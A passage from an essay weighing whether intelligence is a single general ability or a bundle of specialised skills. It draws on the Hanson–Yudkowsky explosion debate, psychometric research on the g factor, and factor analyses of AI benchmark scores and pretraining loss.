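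There is little factual disagreement here. Both sides accept that finite minds specialize and that computers play better chess than people. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines proves less than he seems to want, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory is also a universal computer but isn't a fast learner. But LeCun's sliver isn't much of an objection to foom. Most possible problems have no learnable pattern, and learning to solve them would be useless. A machine that outdid the world at engineering, business and persuasion could fail at nearly all other problems and still take over. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly limit their goal to what people can do and other tasks that have "utility".

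Their own proposal is more relevant to Hanson. They distinguish definitions of intelligence based on the tasks an AI can do from the start from those based on the tasks it can learn to do. They prefer the second kind because it gives researchers one thing to measure, the speed of adaptation, while a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing list of tests. They say their view is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call the ability general and see no reason to use people as the benchmark. LeCun emphasized learning again in May 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* quotes him citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

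Goldfeder and colleagues also call human intelligence a collection of specialized capabilities, which is close to the bundle view. They don't want one AI to fold both proteins and laundry, because with limited resources a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's task. That may well be true, but the specialists could still have something in common. If the same learning method trained both, a better method would improve both.

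The paper argues that fast adaptation takes a variety of models, and it rejects the idea of a single architecture for everything. But it predicts wide benefits from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and from world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions. So LeCun can deny that general intelligence exists and still believe that a few good ideas would speed up learning in many fields.

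### Chollet in 2017 and now

Chollet once denied general intelligence as flatly as LeCun does. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary of his 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He wrote that intelligence is "situational" and that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that the environment, not the brain, now limits human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence is stored in civilization rather than in anyone's head. If he was right, upgrading only a machine's "brain" wouldn't make it much more intelligent.

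Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answers the essay passage by passage. Chollet had written that an octopus is specialized in being an octopus and a human in being human, and he doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus could learn to control its body. Yudkowsky replied that the human specialty is much broader, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. The Moon is unlike anything our ancestors knew, but learning from past experience still works there. He added that a person at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as people learn to fly aeroplanes.

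He illustrates degrees of generality with coins. One predictor always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is perfect for a coin with that bias but useless for one that lands heads 7 percent of the time. Laplace's rule, an old formula in probability theory, starts at 50 percent and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 7 heads and 93 tails, that is 8/102, or about 8 percent. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it will never detect that a sequence is repeating heads, tails, tails, as a person will. None of these predictors is universal, yet they differ in how much they can learn. This seems a good answer to Chollet's and LeCun's claims that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

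It is a weaker answer to the claim about the environment. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached a far superhuman level at the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. It learned without human games, so it didn't need the stored culture of Go players. But the whole environment of Go fits inside a computer, and each game takes almost no time to play. Pinker's point about clinical trials still holds for a learner that needs their results.

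Chollet still judges systems by how they deal with the unfamiliar. In the abstract for his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he asks for tests of how well AI systems infer rules, explore new environments and acquire skills efficiently, "as humans do". But he now sounds very unlike Hanson on whether there is something compact to discover. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, interviewed him in March 2026, and one chapter of the recording is titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do about everything people can do mentally. According to Summify's summary of the interview, *François Chollet*, he thinks the answer may be yes, if the code can draw on a large base of knowledge, and he expects AGI by about 2030. His company, Ndea, is looking for the principles such a program would need.

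Ten thousand lines of code would be very much like a theory of intelligence. A single team could find it, and it would fit in a book. The knowledge base would still have to contain a lot of the detail that Hanson considers most of the work, though a team could copy much of it from what people have already written down.

Chollet's current view leaves little room for an explosion in intelligence as he defines it. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a 2026 post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, since at some point the ball is already nearly round. Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit and can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, from external tools.

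The room for improvement depends on how close people are to the limit, and the picture of the ball doesn't show how close that is. If human learning is 80 percent as efficient as the best possible, a perfect learner would be only 1.25 times as efficient as a person. If it is 1 percent as efficient, a perfect learner would be 100 times as efficient.

Towell accepts that people learn well from few examples but thinks Chollet left out something important. A person can record 500 variables in a notebook but can think about only seven or so at once, and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among many parts of a molecule. The figure of seven is rough, and AlphaFold's success doesn't show that it learned efficiently. But that second point helps Towell's case, since a system can apparently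 learn less efficiently than a person and still solve problems that people couldn't, so a limit on Chollet's ratio doesn't limit what machines can do.

### What a definition can settle

This is close to Yudkowsky's general complaint about definitions. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot. If someone asks what they mean by "fire", they would do better to point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks than to call it the release of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, because that answer is already a theory. He is just as cautious about his own definition of intelligence, which he treats as part of his theory of the explosion, and he admits that it may not be the right one for studying the subject.

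"Choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality," he writes. One of his examples is a proposal to count a machine as improving itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that could produce it) rises. For an isolated deterministic machine, this length provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But a machine could invent powerful technology without its shortest description getting much longer. Anyone who uses the proof to argue against an explosion therefore has to show that the machine would need to increase its Kolmogorov complexity.

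Chollet, however, objected in *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, a 2020 podcast clip, that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. His objection is fair, because people can easily picture intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could use to improve itself, and forget that this is an assumption.

Yudkowsky's objection defeats any argument that infers from the meaning of "intelligence" alone that no sudden intelligence explosion will happen. *The Betterness Explosion* sometimes reads like such an argument. But Hanson also claims that broad competence takes thousands of modules and that a small project can't improve them all quickly. He could ask, without using the word "intelligence", how one team would get better than the rest of the world at engineering, finance and persuasion within weeks, and Yudkowsky's objection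 doesn't answer that question.

Yudkowsky tries to do without a definition of intelligence, suggesting that it is "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds and invent guns, and which a machine might have "in large quantities". Even this assumes that a single kind of stuff lies behind all these tasks. Hanson would accept the list of tasks but doubts the assumption. Chemists who believed in phlogiston made the same kind of assumption and were wrong.

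## Why human test scores correlate

The best-known evidence that many mental tasks draw on a single underlying ability comes from intelligence tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at repeating digits backwards and continuing a series of shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is among the most replicated findings in their field. It seems to count against the view that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, because abilities with nothing in common should vary independently.

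### How to extract a general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the correlation between test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single general capacity, g. Today g also refers to a statistic, the general factor in human test scores, which summarises how far scores on different tests rise and fall together.

To calculate g, a researcher first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1. Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. The total variance of ten tests is then 10. The researcher then uses a computer to find the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If that sum has a variance of 5, it accounts for half of the total. A test's correlation with the sum is its g loading. Strictly speaking, this procedure gives the first principal component.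 Factor analysis, which Spearman pioneered, excludes the variance specific to each test, but the two methods usually give similar results.

The general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in modern sets of tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) analysed the scores of 1,091 people, mostly from the Edinburgh area, on ten tests taken at about age 70. All 45 correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.16, between remembering pairs of words and remembering a sequence of positions, to 0.62, between two tests of working quickly with symbols. g accounted for about 43 percent of the variance. If the ten tests had been unrelated, it would have accounted for little more than 10 percent.

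Researchers agree on how to calculate g but disagree about what it represents. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two possibilities. If you read several cheap thermometers in many places, their readings will share a factor, temperature, which is real and causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many numbers, but it doesn't cause any of them. If g is like temperature, there may be a single cause that could be increased. If it is like an economic index, raising it means raising the things that go into it, as Hanson says of intelligence.

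### One hundred independent elements

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can have a strong general factor even if there is no general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 elements that vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50, so every test has a variance of 50. Two tests share about 25 elements, so their covariance is about 25 and their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5.

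If people take ten such tests, all the correlations are about equal, so the best weighted sum gives each test the same weight. Its variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which is 55 percent of the total and well within the range for real tests. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a strong g, even though every element varies independently in this population.

Hanson had this in mind when he wrote in 2014 that a common g factor would appear even if mental modules varied independently. He is right, so g alone doesn't establish a common mechanism. But the calculation shows only that a bundle of independent modules could produce the scores, not that one did.

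Which account is true affects how much a single change could improve a mind. If g is a single cause and explains 55 percent of the variance in every test, then each test correlates with it at about 0.74. Raising g by one standard deviation would then raise every score by about 11 points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. In Thomson's model, raising one element by a standard deviation adds about 2 points to the half of the tests that use it and nothing to the rest.

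The simple version of the model doesn't fit real scores very well, though. If each test draws on a fraction p of the elements, the tests correlate at about p. The Edinburgh correlations average 0.39, so tests that each used 39 of the 100 elements would match the average. But if those elements were drawn at random, nearly all the correlations would fall between about 0.25 and 0.5, and the real ones are more spread out. Tests with similar content tend to correlate more strongly with each other, so some of them must share more elements than they would by chance.

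### A common cause, mutual help or overlapping processes

Psychologists have proposed many candidates for a real common cause, including mental energy, brain size, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and how fast the brain processes information. None has won general acceptance in a century of research, which van der Maas and colleagues consider the theory's main weakness. Kovacs and Conway (2019) go further and call g an "illusion of explanation", because naming a statistical factor looks like finding a psychological cause.

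Van der Maas's own proposal, mutualism, borrows an equation from ecology. Abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as a child's vocabulary helps with reasoning and reasoning helps with new words. If x_i is a person's level in ability i, it grows according to

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first part is ordinary growth at rate a_i toward a limit K_i, which depends on genes and environment. The second part is the help from other abilities, with M_ij for the strength of the help that j gives to i. Setting growth to zero shows where each ability ends up:

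x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

An ability settles at its own limit plus a share of every other ability. If two abilities have independent limits and each receives 0.2 of the other, they will correlate at about 0.38, close to the Edinburgh average, though no single cause makes one person better than another at both. If a teacher raises the limit of one ability by 10 points, that ability ends up about 10.4 points higher and the other only about 2.

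In the same equation, the total contribution an ability receives from the others works like k, the number that decides whether a chain reaction dies out. Suppose ten abilities have equal limits and each receives 0.05 from each of the other nine, or 0.45 in all. Every ability then settles at 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times its own limit. If the total were 1 or more, growth would never settle. People do stop improving, so if mutualism is right, their total is below 1, but the equation doesn't require it to be below 1 in every possible mind.

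*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) introduced a theory that is closer to Thomson's. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that in Thomson's model tests sample all the elements equally, whereas Kovacs and Conway think that tests draw on general processes more often than specific ones. The general processes are executive ones, such as controlling attention. A vocabulary test and a spatial test share these, while two spatial tests also share processes for handling space, which explains the clusters. On this account, IQ is an index of specific abilities. But a few processes are involved in almost everything, so process overlap fits the common-mechanism view better than Thomson's hundred equal elements do.

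Correlations alone can't show which account is right. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism with equally strong links implies exactly the same correlations as a single common cause with equal loadings, so researchers have had to look for other kinds of evidence.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised several objections to sampling models like Thomson's. If g comes from overlap, tests that draw on more of the mind should load more highly on g, yet some very narrow tests also load highly. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are clearly related tasks, but their scores often correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing a few of Thomson's elements would slightly lower many scores. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are solid. The objection about brain damage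 seems fair against Thomson's model but has less force against process overlap theory, which includes specific processes that damage could impair.

Gilles Gignac argues against mutualism. If abilities become correlated by helping one another grow, the correlations should be weaker in small children, but he finds that g is stable from age three onward. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that Gignac's main premise is wrong. In its favour, mutualism can explain why tests in early childhood predict later intelligence poorly and why the heritability of g increases with age. It also works when the links between abilities are weak and sparse, which matters because practising one skill usually does little for others. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that all three explanations may be partly true and propose a model that combines them.

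### Schooling

Another approach is to change something and see which scores change with it. Education is the best-studied case. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the benefit. The studies used three designs to avoid this bias. Iodine is the other well-studied case. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* (Bougma, Aboud and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of four designs.

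| What differed | Comparison | Difference in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of education | People with the same earlier test score | 1.2 |
| One more year of education | People before and after a change in the school-leaving law | 2.1 |
| One more year of education | Children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school | 5.2 |
| Iodine supply | Randomized trials in mothers | 10.2 |
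| Iodine supply | Non-randomized trials in mothers or infants | 6.9 |
| Iodine supply | Children grouped by their mother's iodine status | 7.8 |
| Iodine supply | Children grouped by their own status at birth | 8.1 |

Changes in compulsory schooling laws probably give the most convincing estimate of how much schooling raises test scores. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory school, and municipalities made the change at different times. Men who had to stay in school longer scored about 3.7 IQ points higher per extra year when the army tested them. In studies of this kind, the benefit showed no sign of fading, even among people around 70.

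The other two figures need more caution. The birthday studies compare neighbouring school years, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that tracked the gains into adulthood. In those studies, a year of school also added 6.2 points on tests of the kind of material schools teach, but only 3.8 on other tests. The 1.2-point estimate relies on an early test to correct for pre-existing differences, and an imprecise test corrects for only part of them. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a 2024 paper, finds that the benefit of higher education shrinks when the analysis accounts for this imprecision.

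Schooling improved every broad category of ability in the meta-analysis, but most of the studies looked at particular tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether g itself had risen. The Edinburgh data allow a more direct check because most of the 1,091 people had also taken an intelligence test at age 11. If education raises g, all ten scores at age 70 should rise in proportion to their g loadings. Ritchie and colleagues compared models in which education acts on g, on individual tests directly, or on both. The model with only direct effects on individual tests fit best. In that model, education was linked to seven of the ten tests, but not to the three that ask people to hold a series of digits, letters or positions in mind. The strongest link was with memory for stories, where a little over a year of extra schooling went with a score about 0.15 standard deviations higher.

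This is one study of older people who had left school half a century earlier, and a single childhood test can't show how each of their abilities changed. Still, the result fits the bundle view well. Teachers can raise many scores, but apparently they do it by teaching many things, and a year of school adds a few points.

A more recent result suggests that education improves more than the skills schools teach. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* used a mobile game to test 397,162 people in 38 countries on navigation, which few schools teach. More educated players did slightly better on average, though the difference ranged from nothing in India to 0.15 standard deviations in Romania. Britain raised its school-leaving age in 1972, and comparing players on either side of that reform indicated that education was a cause. The extra year of school doesn't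 seem to have changed the structure of the brain in the long term, according to *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, which studied thousands of people.

### Iodine and working memory

Iodine looks much more like a single factor. The body needs it to make thyroid hormones, which regulate how brain cells migrate and how their fibres become insulated. In one randomized trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, children whose mothers had received a single injection of iodized oil during pregnancy later scored 115 on a development test, against 103 in the placebo group. Deficiency was common in rich countries too until the 1920s. American producers began iodizing salt in 1924, and the switch was quick, according to Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*. So one cheap substance can make a large difference to many children's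 minds at once.

But iodine works by preventing harm, like Hanson's example of taking away a sedative, and its effect depends heavily on timing. Bougma and colleagues describe mixed results in trials with schoolchildren. A trial in Indonesia found no significant difference, while in Albania and New Zealand about half of the subtests improved. *Diet and the Developing Brain* reports better nonverbal IQ among teenagers in three of four studies, but little evidence of gains in other abilities. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* describes even the trials in pregnant women with mild to moderate deficiency as inconclusive. The estimate of 10.2 points comes from only two randomized trials, and the second, in Peru, found a 5-point difference that could have been due to chance.

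Most of the studies of young children reported only total scores, so they can't show whether iodine acts on g. *The g beyond Spearman's g* (Flynn, te Nijenhuis and Metzen, 2014) examined subtest scores in people with iodine deficiency, brain injuries, or exposure to alcohol or cocaine before birth. If these harms affect a common cause, they should lower scores most on the tests with the highest g loadings. The correlation between damage and loading ranged from −0.23 to 0.12 and averaged zero. The iodine data covered just 196 people, so this is weak evidence about iodine in particular. The result doesn't clearly support Thomson either, because damage spread evenly across all of his elements would also lower scores most on high-loading tests, which draw on more elements.

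Jensen called the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores "hollow" because the gains weren't largest on the tests that correlate most strongly with g. By that standard, the effects of a serious brain injury would be hollow too. This seems a good reason not to use g to judge whether a change in someone's abilities is real. An inventor who could improve a thousand useful skills wouldn't care whether the gains lined up with g.

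If process overlap is right, training working memory should be a promising way to improve many abilities, because so many tasks depend on it. But Ritchie and colleagues cite reviews that found improvement only on working-memory tasks and closely related ones, not on reasoning or arithmetic, though at least one review of training in older adults may be more favourable. Perhaps people only learn tricks for the exercises, and their underlying capacity doesn't change. If so, a larger working memory might still be useful, but the results show that knowing roughly where a shared process lies isn't enough to improve it.

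### Can anyone extrapolate g?

According to Aaronson, his friend Sarah Constantin, a writer, brought g into his argument with Pinker by pointing out that Pinker himself defends g as a valid measure. It accounts for a large part of the differences in people's scores and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. So it may measure something that would still make sense well above the highest human level, though not "to godlike infinity".

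Pinker answered that g is useful for studying differences among people and "completely irrelevant to AI". In his view, it describes variation within the narrow human range and probably reflects overall neural fitness. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better suspension and sound system too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work. He added that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

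The example of the digits shows that a test can stop measuring intelligence when a program passes it in some other way, but not that whatever the test measures in people can't go far beyond the human maximum. Pinker's comparison with cars is stronger than his argument needs. Expensive cars tend to have better engines and sound systems because the manufacturer spent more on both. The budget is a common cause that the manufacturer can increase, but a bigger budget isn't a discovery about how cars work.

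An argument by Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, supports Pinker. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes it in his essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, so people would differ in mental ability even if a healthy brain were hard to improve. Grace writes that you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece, but that doesn't mean you can make it better by adding one. If much of g reflects how many small things have gone wrong, someone with a very high g has a brain with few faults, and there may be little left to fix.

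Under Thomson's model, Constantin could be right that there is room for intelligence above the human level, even if there is nothing general to discover. Suppose someone is one standard deviation above average on all 100 elements. About one person in six is that good at any given element, so none of these abilities is remarkable alone. But each test adds up 50 elements, so this person would score about 7 standard deviations above average, an IQ of roughly 206. Alexander mentions a more extreme estimate by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who similarly combined many small genetic effects and calculated that genetic engineering might produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. Building such a mind would require improving many parts. Both calculations also assume that the gains keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed, and Pinker would object to that assumption.

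## Whether AI systems have one general ability

Researchers have calculated g for language models, using benchmarks in place of tests, although Pinker thought that g had no bearing on AI. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others too, as we would expect if a single factor lay behind most of what a model can do. This can be tested better in machines than in people, because a developer can train two models that differ in a single respect and see which scores change, which is impossible with two children.

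### From three factors to one

Early evidence suggested that language models have several abilities rather than one general ability. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed how a range of models did on HELM, a large collection of benchmark tasks, and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting text). The three didn't always improve together. Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modeling. They warned that a different set of tasks might produce different factors.

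Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers and used them to predict its performance on other tasks. The same year, Ilić and Gignac ran a factor analysis on 591 models and found that one factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, more than g usually does in people. They thought this factor measured achievement, meaning what the models had already learned, and found little sign that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

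Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. Krakauer left out the science benchmark and used the other four to compare periods.

| Models compared | Benchmarks | Number of models | Variance in the first component |
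|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| The same, after subtracting the trend over time | 5 | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 4 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer takes the decline in the last three rows as a sign that models are specializing. The decline first appeared around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem at length before answering. But with only four models, even unrelated scores would often give a first component nearly as large as 64 percent, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor.

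Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and correlates what is left of the scores. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24, which he sees as evidence of separate abilities hidden under the general one. But an average of about −0.25 is expected whatever the tests measure. Subtracting what five tests have in common makes each model's leftovers add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programs (0.53), so some abilities do seem to cluster, as they do in people.

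### How Epoch's index works

The best-known single number for AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI now calculates by combining 41 benchmarks. Easy benchmarks stop being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks, and hard ones can't distinguish between older models that all score near zero. Epoch therefore needs a way to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

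It assumes that each model has one ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score about 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent and one at 160 about 88 percent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores come closest to all the known ones. If model A took benchmarks 1 and 2 and model B took benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 put both models on the same scale, and benchmarks 1 and 3 can then be placed on it too.

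The index has arbitrary units, which Epoch AI sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scores 150. When the index started, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures how long a task can be (in human working time) before a model becomes likely to fail at it. In Epoch AI's list of scores up to early August 2026, Claude Fable 5 is highest at 162.5, but several other models are within its margin of error. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

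The formula assumes a single ability, so the index can't be evidence that one exists. A program could also fit a single number to people's scores in cooking, swimming and French. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, the size of each step on the index also depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The relevant evidence is that one number predicts the separate scores quite well. Across pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean two benchmarks put the models in the same order. For pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median is still 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs in the same category.

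Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of models' benchmark scores accounts for about half the variance, and that the benchmarks with the largest weights in it all have positive weights. The second component is only borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are relatively good at operating a computer and doing office work, and relatively bad at understanding images and at the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

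Epoch's explanation is that Anthropic worked hard on coding and computer use, and that this work didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one underlying ability controlled everything, a developer could only raise or lower that ability, and its priorities wouldn't affect the pattern of scores. Epoch calls this the "deep" world, which is close to the common-mechanism view. In its "contingent" world, as in the bundle view, each ability takes unrelated work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. The benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds, and Epoch considers the Claude component only slight evidence for the contingent one.

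### Why scores would rise together anyway

All of these studies have the problem that their models are very unequal. Some took thousands of times more computing power to train than others, and these also tend to be newer and to have learned from more and better data. More computing power and data will probably improve most of a language model's abilities, even if those abilities are separate.

Suppose models have five abilities with nothing in common except that each improves with scale, and that differences in scale account for 90 percent of the variance in each score. Any two scores would then correlate at 0.9, and the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 92 percent, of the total variance, close to the 90 percent Krakauer found. Among models of the same scale, the scores would not correlate.

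This problem is more like the one in Pinker's comparison with cars, where the common cause is the manufacturer's budget. The tests can correlate without sharing anything inside the AI model, whereas in Thomson's model they correlate because they draw on some of the same elements.

Epoch acknowledges the problem. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, so a benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with others covering a similar period. Krakauer tries to correct for this by subtracting the average improvement over time from every score. All ten correlations stay positive, and the first component still accounts for 77 percent of the variance. But companies release large and small models in the same month, so correcting for release date leaves much of the difference in scale between models.

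Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factors in earlier studies, including the one by Ruan and colleagues, are largely proxies for model size. In his own statistical model, size influences a set of abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. When he fits it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappears. His model also predicts scores on benchmarks it hasn't seen better than Ruan's method does. So a large part of the general factor in AI seems to reflect model size.

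The abilities might still share a common mechanism. If size works by improving that mechanism, subtracting the effect of size would remove the evidence for it along with the confound. In the car factory, separate teams spend the budget on the engine and on the sound system, whereas in pretraining one automatic procedure turns computing power and text into all the abilities together, and nobody has to divide the extra computing power among them.

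One way to test for a general ability would be to change only the learning method while holding computing power and training data fixed. If a better method raised scores on nearly every task, including tasks its inventors didn't have in mind, that would be good evidence that a general ability exists and can be improved. A second experiment would add training in one skill and measure the effect on all the others. Most published scores come from neither kind of experiment, because companies change model size, data and method at once and rarely report how much they changed each.

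Data may contribute more to AI progress than most people assume. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of yearly training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny by current standards, and the tests were fairly easy. Still, better methods raised average performance across ten benchmarks when the data stayed the same. This is some support for a shared mechanism, though an average can't show whether all ten improved.

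### Pretraining loss as a single dial

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most direct case from a leading AI company that AI's capabilities share a common mechanism. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from one process, training a program to compress a very large body of data. He writes that modern AI can look from afar like ordinary software, with a diverse set of techniques for specific capabilities, but he thinks most of these techniques only harness the intelligence this much simpler process produces.

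Compression and prediction are the same task here. A program that can predict text can give likely continuations short codes and unlikely ones long codes. An ideal code uses one bit for a continuation with a probability of one half and two bits for one with a probability of one quarter. Pretraining loss therefore also measures how far a model could compress the text. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to one bit for each token, the small piece of text that a model predicts at each step.

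Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models hadn't seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss is a logarithm, so a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next token from 37 to 47 percent.

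Kearns gives the usual explanation of why getting slightly better at predicting the next token would help a model prove theorems. Text on the internet records people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that has already learned spelling and grammar can improve its predictions only by getting better at following the argument or the calculation. After "so the answer is", for example, the best way to predict the next number is to work it out.

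Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate. They don't always improve together, though. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss differed little between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch's index. In a cleaner example from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

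Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect that difference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of his company's models in reply to Pachocki. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on Epoch's index and almost no change in loss, so Kaplan thinks loss leaves out much of what makes models capable.

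Developers can improve AI systems broadly in at least two ways, by scaling up pretraining or reinforcement learning. That is still far fewer than the thousands of modules that Hanson thinks a broadly capable system needs. But neither method is as simple as it sounds. To do more reinforcement learning, developers have to build many practice tasks and ways of grading them, and Epoch notes that they spend heavily on ones for particular industries.

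Loss is also an average over many predictions, so it has the same weakness as Hanson's average over mental tasks. A model's loss can fall because it has improved slightly on every kind of text or because it has improved a lot on one kind. OpenAI measured loss on a sample of code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the details developers adjust. More code in training might lower this loss without making the model better at history. Separate losses for code, fiction, proofs and conversation would be much better evidence of whether pretraining improves all abilities together.

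### The acceleration of 2026

Pachocki's figures attracted attention mainly because they showed the loss suddenly falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, by fitting two straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to the 0.76 of the model that did groundbreaking mathematics would have taken OpenAI nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take just under a year at the new one. Other reasonable ways of drawing the lines give ratios from four to ten.

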